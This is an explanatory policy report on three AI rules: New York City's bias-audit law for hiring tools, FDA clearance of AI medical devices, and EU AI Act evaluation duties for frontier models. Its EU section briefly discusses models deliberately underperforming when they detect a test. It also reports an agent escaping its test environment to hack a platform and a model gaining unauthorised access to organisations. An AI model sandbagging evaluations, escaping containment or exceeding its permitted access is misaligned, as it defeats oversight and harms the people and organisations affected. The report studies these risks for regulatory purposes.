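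In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because the denominator is always the selection rate of the most-selected group. This happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires the employer to publish. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool.

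The auditors knew about many of these weaknesses. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, most of whom sold audits or related services. Several described trouble getting data. The law doesn't require developers to cooperate, and some developers refused to hand over records or pointed to non-disclosure agreements. One interviewee had to be "kind of aggressive" with a developer to get the data needed for the audit.

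The same interviewee said that the guidance barely covers how to choose the data, so an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results". Another interviewee described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) attributes such problems to the rules, which leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

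The interviews can't show how often auditors bend results, since people rarely admit to it and some firms that had published audits declined to take part. But the published reports give some reason for suspicion. One auditor graded whether each tool "passed", including tools for which most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, though clients may have chosen not to publish failed audits.

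### How the city enforced the law

DCWP waited for complaints instead of looking for violations. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner described an "education-first approach" and said there hadn't been a significant number of complaints.

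The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying, because applicants can't easily spot a violation or report it. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant whose employer has broken the law by not disclosing a tool has no obvious way of learning that one was used.

Even people who did notice might not have been able to reach DCWP. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to a law firm's account of the audit, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

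The Comptroller also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. DLA Piper reports that DCWP hadn't used its own workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 may not all be actual violations, and one company could account for several of them. Still, if DCWP missed most of the problems in documents that employers had published, it was unlikely to catch an employer that published nothing.

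The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, proper routing of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. The interviews and demonstrations could matter most, because an official who sees how a company uses a score can judge whether the law applies, which the Cornell students could not do from a website.

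Enforcement has since become more likely. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division at DCWP. The agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The firm advises companies to list any hiring tools that the law might cover. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144, so even a few fines would change what employers expect. But more staff won't change the definition of a covered tool, so an employer can still avoid the law by giving the tool's score slightly less weight.

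### Why an employer might prefer not to know

An audit can create evidence against the employer that pays for it. US law bans some hiring practices that disadvantage one group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Lawyers call this effect disparate impact, and claims of it usually start with the impact ratio. Applicants normally struggle to get the figures because they see only their own rejection, but Local Law 144 requires the employer to calculate the ratio and post it online.

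The law firm Ogletree Deakins also warns that, under an amendment to New York State's Human Rights Law, an employer that keeps using a tool after its data show a disparate impact takes a greater legal risk. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, defending such a practice involves showing that it serves a business need that no less discriminatory practice could meet. An employer that has never measured the impact is in a weaker position morally, but it hasn't created evidence that others could use against it.

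Wright and colleagues describe two ways an employer can respond. It can practice deliberate ignorance, avoiding the audit so that there is nothing to find, or it can commission the audit and publish it only if the result is good.

A rough calculation, with invented figures like those in the earlier incentive model, shows why either might save money. Suppose publishing a low ratio raises the chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit by five percentage points, an expected cost of $100,000. The maximum fine for one violation that lasts all year is $547,500, so keeping quiet is cheaper if the chance of paying that fine is below about 18%. Until recently, that chance was probably close to zero.

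Wright and colleagues argue that lawsuits can cost much more than the city's fines. But the settlement they cite, over the software that rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, less than a year of maximum fines. Still, their argument only requires lawsuits to be more likely than fines, not more expensive.

There is some evidence that employers withhold bad results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool. But more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contain a low ratio, so many employers do publish unflattering figures.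 Fear of lawsuits probably leads some employers to withhold audits, but it can't fully explain posting rates of 2% or 5%. Employers' freedom to declare a tool exempt seems at least as important, because doing so costs nothing and carries little legal risk.

The risk of federal enforcement may have fallen since these studies. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a federal memo in June 2026 argued against enforcing disparate impact rules. Employers still face private lawsuits and state law. Mills also describes two suits against developers themselves, one against Workday over discrimination and one against Eightfold AI over consumer reporting rules. Losing such cases would give developers a reason to test their tools before selling them, which Local Law 144 does not do.

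Reuel and colleagues suggested safe harbours for developers that report problems. A safe harbour that protected employers that test a hiring tool and publish the results would also be the most direct way to address the legal risk of finding bias. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered one for audits under local or state laws. New York City couldn't provide full protection alone, since a city can't excuse employers from federal or state law.

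The drawback of a broad safe harbour is that an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and be immune from claims by the applicants it rejected. A narrower version might protect the employer for, say, six months after a bad result, on condition that it fixes the tool or stops using it. Applicants whom the tool had already rejected should probably keep their right to sue. The employer would then still face some legal risk, but it would have more reason to check the tool for bias than it does now.

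The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel conduct a "privileged review" of their audits. Employers can usually keep such a review out of court. It may lead them to fix some tools, but applicants and researchers would learn nothing from it.

Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio. Employers could then no longer comply by publishing a very low ratio. Without other changes, this would give employers more reason to seek exemption and auditors more reason to choose favorable data. It would work better alongside their proposal to cover every tool that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

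### The case for the law

The law's defenders can fairly say that it was a first attempt and that it put something in place. One interviewee compared it to "the first pancake", which usually comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

The law did create a market for bias audits. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing firms in their sample, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their own firm built to automate the required tests. A supply of experienced auditors makes it easier for other governments to pass stricter laws. But DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and employers choose and pay them, so a firm that finds serious problems may lose business to one that finds none. Some early audits were done by another department of the same employer.

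The more valuable work often happened outside the audit. Several interviewees said the audit gave clients a reason to organise their data, train staff or write down for the first time how they used AI. One called it a "golden opportunity" to change a client's organisation. The interviewees sell these services, but their claim is plausible. A company can't calculate an impact ratio without finding out which tools it uses and which applicants are rejected, and many companies had apparently never checked.

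The law has also led to public data on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups. Outsiders had almost none before 2023. Gerchick and colleagues have published a dataset with the results of all 116 audits and the code they used to extract them. Much of the credit belongs to the researchers, who spent hundreds of hours on the work because the city keeps no central collection and employers often replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address. A requirement to file each audit with DCWP in a standard format would have saved most of that effort.

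Job seekers have gained much less. The law's supporters hoped that applicants would read the audits and avoid biased employers. The Cornell students often couldn't find the documents after half an hour of searching, and none of the reports they found explained the figures well enough for an ordinary reader to act on. An applicant who found an impact ratio of 0.75 still wouldn't know whether to ask for a human reviewer, because nobody has to publish the same ratio for human reviewers.

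The same gap makes it hard to tell whether employers that stopped using hiring software now discriminate less. The company that stopped using it for New York jobs reduced algorithmic bias there, but its recruiters may discriminate more than the software did. Only a comparison of hiring outcomes before and after the change could show whether they do, and the law doesn't produce that comparison.

Illinois, by contrast, has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The ban gives employers a reason to test for discrimination to protect themselves, but they still have a reason to keep a bad result private.

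The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) calls for a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study relies on what employers choose to publish, it will face null compliance again. To avoid that, the city would have to ask employers which tools they use, including those they consider exempt.

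## AI medical devices cleared in the United States without patient outcome trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before companies can sell them. This is much stricter than New York City's law on hiring software, which doesn't require any official to check an audit before an employer uses the tool. FDA reviewers examine test results and often put an application on hold until the developer fixes problems with them. But they seldom ask for evidence that patients do better when doctors use the device, and developers seldom collect it on their own.

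The FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Most analyse medical images. For example, a device might mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, or move a scan that may show bleeding in the brain to the top of a radiologist's list.

### How the 510(k) route works

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the developer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and July 2023, and found that 668 of them (97%) took this route.

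The FDA's draft guidance *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification* (2023) explains how reviewers compare a new device with an older one, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the developer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Because the review relies on this comparison, it is possible that neither developer has ever measured the effect on patients.

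The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, in a chain that goes back several generations. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the AI devices cleared through this route trace back to devices that didn't use AI.

Developers can often show equivalence without any clinical data. US law requires the FDA to ask for the "least burdensome" evidence needed to decide whether the devices are equivalent, so the agency can't demand a trial just because it would be informative. It may ask for clinical data if the new device is for different patients or uses different technology than the predicate, if laboratory tests can't establish equivalence, or if a new risk has been found with the predicate.

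Even then, the "clinical data" need not come from a trial. The guidance gives the example of imaging software with a new feature that enhances images of one organ. Developers can often test such software on a phantom, an artificial object that stands in for the body. If no phantom models the organ accurately, the FDA recommends using images from real patients, which a hospital archive may already contain.

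Two other routes have stricter requirements. De Novo review is for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk device that have no predicate, and the developer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and requires clinical evidence. Only 23 of the 691 devices went through either route.

### Three levels of evidence

Evidence about a medical AI device can come from stored data, from clinical use or from patients' outcomes.

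| Level | What the tester does | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored data | Runs the software on old scans with known diagnoses | Whether doctors will act on its output |
| Performance in clinical use | Watches doctors use it with current patients | Whether patients live longer or feel better |
| Effect on patients | Compares the health of patients treated with and without it | Whether the result holds in other hospitals or for later versions |

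Results can change a lot between levels, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 60 of them have cancer. A radiologist working alone finds 48 of the cancers (80%). The software alone flags 54 (90%), so it looks clearly better on stored images.

The radiologist would have found most of those 54 cancers anyway. If the software flags eight of the 12 that the radiologist missed, and the radiologist accepts five of those flags, together they find 53 cancers, or 88%. If the software also flags 5% of the healthy women, the radiologist has 497 false alarms to consider, and some of these women will have unnecessary biopsies.

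Accuracy figures do not show how finding the five extra cancers affects patients. Earlier treatment might save one woman's life. Another woman might have done equally well if her doctor had found the cancer a year later, and a third might have a cancer so slow-growing that it would never have made her ill.

Developers can also run a multi-reader study, which falls between the first two levels. Several radiologists read the same stored scans with and without the software, and the tester compares their accuracy. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the FDA commonly recommends such studies for software intended to improve a radiologist's reading. These studies measure how doctors interpret the software's output, but under test conditions where no patient's treatment depends on the reading.

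Outcome trials need far more people than accuracy tests. If a trial compares two equal groups with death rates p₁ and p₂, the number of patients it needs in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. Detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 patients per group, or 13,500 in all. By contrast, the median sample in the FDA documents that Lin and colleagues read was 300 patients. If half of them had the disease, a tester could estimate the share of cases the software catches to within about five percentage points, which is often good enough.

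### The count of 1,357 devices

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used software to search PubMed, an index of medical papers, for each device's name alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's web pages about the devices and searched PubMed for papers linked to those numbers. Reviewers extracted the details of each trial by hand.

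A trial qualified, finished or not, if it was listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of clinical studies, and was linked to an authorised device. It counted as patient-centred only if its primary endpoint, the main result it was designed to measure, was something that matters directly to patients: survival, major illness such as a stroke, hospital admission, quality of life, the ability to carry out daily activities, or symptoms that interfere with daily life. Diagnostic accuracy and faster workflow didn't count.

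The researchers found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve had posted results on the register, and 12 had led to a journal article. The primary endpoint was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health for 28 devices, a process measure such as workflow for three, and patient-centred for only three. Having a patient-centred endpoint doesn't mean that patients' health improved.

Most of the 34 trials were also small. Nine had fewer than 100 participants and another 16 had no more than 500. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older people. Five of the 12 trials of heart devices excluded pregnant women, though doctors may still use those devices on pregnant women.

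The true number of devices with outcome evidence is probably higher than three. A trial that began after clearance may never appear on the FDA's page for the device, and the PubMed search could easily miss a paper that uses a different product name. The study also leaves out unregistered research and anything companies keep private. Its count of 12 devices with publications covers only papers linked to registered trials, whereas Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research on 272 of their 691 devices. They also found that the FDA documents for 53 devices, about 8%, mentioned prospective data (collected after the study began). That is three times the share with a registered trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues classify four of their 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective, so some of the labels are unreliable.

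But the conclusion would hold even if the search missed nine out of every ten devices with a patient-centred trial, because the true number would be only 30, or about 2%.

Lin and colleagues read the summaries that the FDA publishes with its decisions, and also found three devices with reported patient outcomes. Six summaries reported randomised trials. Their definition of patient outcomes was looser and included vital signs, so these may not be the same three devices. The summaries also give little detail. The federal regulation, as published on eCFR, requires only "a brief discussion" of the tests, and 323 of the 691 summaries didn't give the study's design. The FDA's reviewers may have seen evidence that the summaries leave out.

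The study had no comparison group of ordinary medical devices, so the lack of patient outcome trials may have little to do with AI. The 510(k) rules are the same for devices without software.

The share of devices with trials varies widely by specialty. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials for three of 1,059 radiology devices (0.3%) and 12 of 126 heart devices (9.5%). One likely reason is that hospitals keep large archives of old scans, so a radiology company can test its software without recruiting patients. A company whose device needs a new kind of measurement has to recruit patients anyway, so it has little reason not to register a trial.

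### Why developers stop at clearance

Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the lack of patient outcome trials to financial incentives, the 510(k) rules and the practical difficulty of running trials, which they say reinforce one another. Health AI start-ups raise money in short cycles, and investors value them largely on whether they have FDA clearance. Insurers may then pay for a cleared device whether or not anyone has shown that it helps patients. The researchers base this explanation on earlier literature and didn't interview developers or investors, or try to rank the causes. The explanation fits their data well, but so would others, such as developers assuming that a more accurate diagnosis must be good for patients.

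A device needs more than clearance to get a permanent billing code, according to ACR's comments to the FDA (ACR 2026). The American Medical Association, which controls the codes, also looks for widespread use and robust published clinical evidence. However, data from a 510(k) application can form part of that evidence, so a developer may be able to get a code without an outcome trial.

The FDA's fees are too low to explain much of the lack of patient outcome trials. The agency charged $26,067 to review a 510(k) in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA User Fees 2026*, and small businesses paid a quarter of that. The fee for premarket approval was $579,272, and RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that it has since risen to $636,732. Most manufacturers also pay a yearly registration fee, now $13,785, according to the FDA's *Medical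 Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. At an assumed $1,000 per patient, the trial of 13,500 patients described above would cost $13.5 million, about 500 times the 510(k) fee.

The 510(k) route is also fairly quick. The FDA's database shows that the agency received an application for Annalise Enterprise, an AI triage product, on 28 November 2025 and cleared the product 95 days later, on 3 March 2026. To run an outcome trial, researchers have to recruit patients at several hospitals, connect the software to different record systems, train the staff and wait for patient outcomes. The developer may have replaced the tested version by the time the trial ends.

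A developer whose cleared device already sells could also lose customers if a trial has a disappointing result. If the result is good, competitors may share the benefit by claiming that their products are equivalent.

### What hospitals can test themselves

Hospitals could fill part of the gap by testing devices on their own patients. Many radiology practices find that AI models don't perform as expected on their patients, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026).

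ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% had evaluated it for bias and 79% had monitored it after introducing it, according to Healthcare Dive. But a hospital could answer yes after testing only one model out of ten, and ASTP found that fewer hospitals tested all or most of their models.

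A separate study in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have run such tests. Both surveys include software that isn't a medical device, such as scheduling tools, so they are better evidence of hospitals' general capacity to test software than of how carefully hospitals test cleared devices.

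ACR says radiology practices get no dedicated payment for checking or monitoring AI. Large institutions may absorb the cost, but most practices, especially small ones, have to rely on what the manufacturer tells them. ACR represents the people who would receive such a payment, but its claim fits the finding about profit margins.

*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 43 non-profit health systems in autumn 2024. About 90% had deployed AI for imaging in at least some areas. Only 19% of those working on AI for diagnosis, just five organisations, reported a high degree of success, though others may have had moderate success. While 74% always measured how much staff used an AI tool, which doesn't show whether the tool helps patients, only 17% always measured its effect on health disparities.

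Few hospitals could measure patient outcomes on their own. A hospital with 150 confirmed cases of a disease can estimate how many the software catches, but it would need thousands of patients to detect a modest change in deaths. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a national registry that pools results from many sites, which helps identify where a device's accuracy is slipping. Without a comparison group, though, it is hard to tell from a registry whether the device makes patients better off.

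### Do these devices need outcome trials?

Developers can fairly argue that many of these devices are low-risk aids. If software measures the volume of an organ that a technician used to outline by hand, the main question is whether the measurement is accurate, and developers can test that on stored scans. Accuracy can also be enough where doctors already know that treatment works. For example, software that detects dangerous bleeds doesn't need a new trial to show that treating them helps patients.

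Harrison.ai, the Australian company behind Annalise Enterprise, argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that even multi-reader studies are too expensive and often unlike real practice. It says accuracy on stored images should usually be enough for clearance, because doctors check the software's suggestions. It also says delay harms patients, since the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and rural patients may wait longest to have their scans read. The company has a commercial interest in cheaper clearance, but patients do lose out when a useful tool arrives late.

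ACR partly agrees. It suggests that if the FDA limits a device to people qualified to read the images without it, the agency could drop the requirement for reader studies and rely on the software's accuracy alone.

This argument works best when a doctor can see that the software is wrong, which is often not possible in cancer screening. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the FDA's point that a doctor looking at a mammogram often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Screening is also where finding more disease is least certain to help patients. The case for outcome trials is therefore much stronger for screening tools than for measuring tools.

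The small number of reported injuries is limited evidence that these devices are safe. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports of adverse events, involving 36 of the 691 devices. Most were malfunctions, but 30 were injuries and one was a death. Some of the devices are whole machines, such as scanners, so the AI may not have caused these events. But RSNA warns that AI in radiology can fail silently. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, nobody may connect the late diagnosis with the device.

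Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence: tests on diverse stored data before clearance, a study of at least 500 people in real clinics around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 people afterwards with patient-centred endpoints. The largest trial would come after launch, so it wouldn't delay the product. But 2,000 people would often be too few. With 1,000 in each group and a death rate of 5%, a trial could reliably detect a benefit only if the device cut deaths by almost half. Running such a trial for each of the 1,357 devices would take about 2.7 million participants.

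It would make more sense to run fewer, larger trials of the devices that most affect treatment. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't classify devices by risk, so their data don't show how many that would be.

Developers wouldn't need to repeat an outcome trial for every update. The FDA already accepts "predetermined change control plans", in which a developer describes future updates and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can release those updates without a new application. An outcome trial could establish that a type of tool helps patients, and developers could then use accuracy tests to check that each new version performs at least as well. A major change, such as a new disease or a new group of patients, might need another trial.

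### FDA policy in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from the 510(k) requirement. The exemption would have let a company that already had clearance for one detection, diagnosis or triage product launch others without review, provided it monitored them after release and met other conditions. RSNA opposed the idea, and most of the more than 45 comments the FDA received were also against it.

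The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, saying that clearance for one product doesn't show that a company can develop the next one properly. It cited all the products it had cleared in one category over several years. It had put every one of those applications on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the companies already had a similar product on the market.

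Harrison.ai reads the same statistic as a sign that the FDA's expectations are the problem. Both sides could be right, since an unclear standard and careless testing would each lead to holds. Either way, the holds show that 510(k) review is more than a formality, because a poor test can keep a device off the market. The developer then has to improve its evidence of accuracy, but it can still get clearance without measuring any effect on patients.

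Other recent changes do not close that gap. In January 2026, the FDA updated its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that software that analyses images directly still counts as one. New rules on manufacturers' quality management took effect in February, but they concern how companies build and maintain their devices.

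In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate generative AI medical devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper doesn't bind anyone yet. Accuracy on stored data will be harder to rely on for these devices. A tool that looks for one kind of bleed is either right or wrong about each scan, but a model that writes a full report can make many different mistakes, some of which matter much more to the patient than others.

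## The European Union's duty to evaluate the most capable models

FDA reviewers can ask how accurately a device designed to detect bleeding in the brain does so. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so regulators have to decide which of its many uses and misuses a developer should test. The European Union's AI Act focuses on dangers that could affect a large part of society.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that puts one of the most capable models on the market, to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary by the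 law firm Hogan Lovells, also lists adequate cybersecurity as a duty.

### Who the duty covers, and since when

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

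The law uses the amount of computation in training as a rough sign of such capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) as the guideline for a general-purpose model. At 10²⁵, a hundred times as many, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Models that anyone can download are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

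Computing power is easy to measure but only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or to consider what models can do.

The duties began a year before the AI Office could enforce them. EUbusiness reports that providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The table also shows the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which EU legislators have postponed.

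| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Evaluation duties for new models with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models sold before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to run its own tests, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

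### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests are state of the art, who should run them or how long they should take. The European Commission appointed independent experts to fill in these details, and they spent nine months writing a Code of Practice with comments from providers and civil society. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, covers evaluation.

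Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other adequate way. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office can still find a signatory in breach.

Under the Code, testing starts during development. The provider chooses trigger points, such as a certain amount of training, and runs quick tests at each one. It must carry out a full assessment before release, which always covers four risks:

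- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider also has to look for other systemic risks. For each one, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with risk tiers it has already defined, usually by what a model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider has to reduce it and assess the model again before release.

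This comes close to setting a failing score in advance, which most responsible AI frameworks don't require. However, each provider writes its own tiers. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one to be above what the model has reached, but a lenient provider could still put the important tier just above its next model's level.

The Code is stricter about how providers test. Evaluations in the full assessment must be reproducible, and their results must be accurate and apply outside the laboratory. Providers must also work at "elicitation", which means getting a model's best performance, for example by giving it better tools or more computing time. Otherwise a dangerous model could look harmless because the testers used it badly. Providers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and minimise the risk that the model deliberately does worse because it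 has detected the test.

Testers should get enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

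The provider sends its results to the AI Office in a report that includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These examples make it harder to conceal that a good score came from a weak test. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the provider sends an interim version. Unlike the FDA, the AI Office doesn't have to approve anything before release, so its staff may read the full results only after the public has started using the model.

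The public may see much less, because providers have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The Code is also unlikely to fill most of the gaps in reporting on social harms. Its list of topics that providers should consider includes discrimination, privacy and the environment, but not the pay of data labellers, and providers need to test only for risks that they judge to be systemic.

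### When can a regulator demand a test?

The EU's principle of proportionality limits what the AI Office can ask for, because any measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues worked out what this could mean for AI evaluations after a series of workshops at the AI Office. Both lead authors work there, and although they write in a personal capacity, their paper is probably a good guide to thinking within the office.

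A test is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging this by four criteria, each a matter of degree.

| Criterion | What it means | Example of a test that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Conditions resemble those in the real world | A hacking test with no defences and complete information |
| Sensitive | Results change when the model's abilities change | A test that every recent model passes |
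| Specific | The test measures something that contributes to the harm | A general programming exam used to judge hacking |
| Rigorous | The measurement is valid and reliable | A customer service test that an agent can pass by doing nothing |

A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. Burden here means the resources and intrusiveness described in the introduction.

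Suppose a regulator could measure the burden of five tests in staff days and score how informative each one is from 0 to 10, with 2 as the minimum acceptable score.

| Test | Burden | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 days | 1 | Not suitable, because it reveals too little |
| B | 10 days | 3 | Passes |
| C | 30 days | 3 | Not necessary, because B reveals as much for less |
| D | 40 days | 6 | Passes |
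| E | 200 days | 9 | Passes |

Each of the three remaining tests is the least burdensome way to get its level of information. In the balancing step, the regulator has to choose between them by deciding whether the extra information from a harder test is worth the extra burden.

The same test burdens a small company more than a large one, and the AI Office can consider whether a provider caused its own difficulties. For example, if a company leaves four days between finishing a model and launching it, the AI Office could reasonably treat the resulting rush as the company's own doing.

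### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues apply the principle to one scenario, in which a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare the three tests described in the introduction, HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym, and find that each can provide a level of information that neither of the others can provide with less burden. All three can therefore pass the necessity test.

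HonestCyberEval is the easiest to run. The testers plant the flaws and show the model where to look, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

BountyBench tests models in conditions closer to those security experts work in. Its tasks cover more of the attack process, so testers can see where a model gets stuck and are less likely to find that it passes or fails everything. The main burden is setting up several connected computer systems.

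CyberGym's larger number of vulnerabilities makes its results more precise. A model that can exploit one flaw in 20 has a 13% chance of failing every task on a test of 40 independent tasks, which would make it look harmless. With 400 tasks, the chance is practically zero. But every extra task adds to the computing bill, which is already high for AI agents.

None of the three covers every kind of cyberattack. They leave out attacks on encryption, for example.

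A regulator that starts with HonestCyberEval and moves to the harder tests when necessary would stop once it was confident enough in its estimate of the risk. The Code works similarly during development, because worrying results from quick tests should lead to more thorough ones.

This approach saves the most effort on models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous, and probably saves little on the leading ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that, in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Models like these would almost certainly pass a test that shows them where the flaw is, so a regulator might as well start with the harder tests.

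Stopping after a model fails a test is safe only if the testers elicited its full capabilities. The Code exempts its quick tests from the strict rules on elicitation, so a model could fail one because it had poor tools or deliberately underperformed. The full assessment should catch the mistake before release, but by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months.

### Why nobody can yet weigh information against burden

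There is no agreed method for the balancing step. One difficulty is that evaluations provide different kinds of information. BountyBench might better show how a model fails and CyberGym how often it fails, and no formula converts one into the other. The results are also uncertain and depend on details such as how many tasks the testers choose.

A regulator would also need to know how likely the test is to prevent harm. Suppose a test costs €2 million and might lead a provider to fix a flaw that would otherwise cause €1 billion of damage. The test is worth €10 million if the chance of this is 1%, but only €100,000 if the chance is 0.01%. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a new model, and regulators would require the test partly to find out who is right.

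Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the available early signs, such as the training data, the likely number of users and whether people will be able to download the model, then updating the estimate as results come in. They think the precautionary principle in EU law weighs considerably in favour of continuing until the regulator is confident. They accept that the final choice will involve a value judgement.

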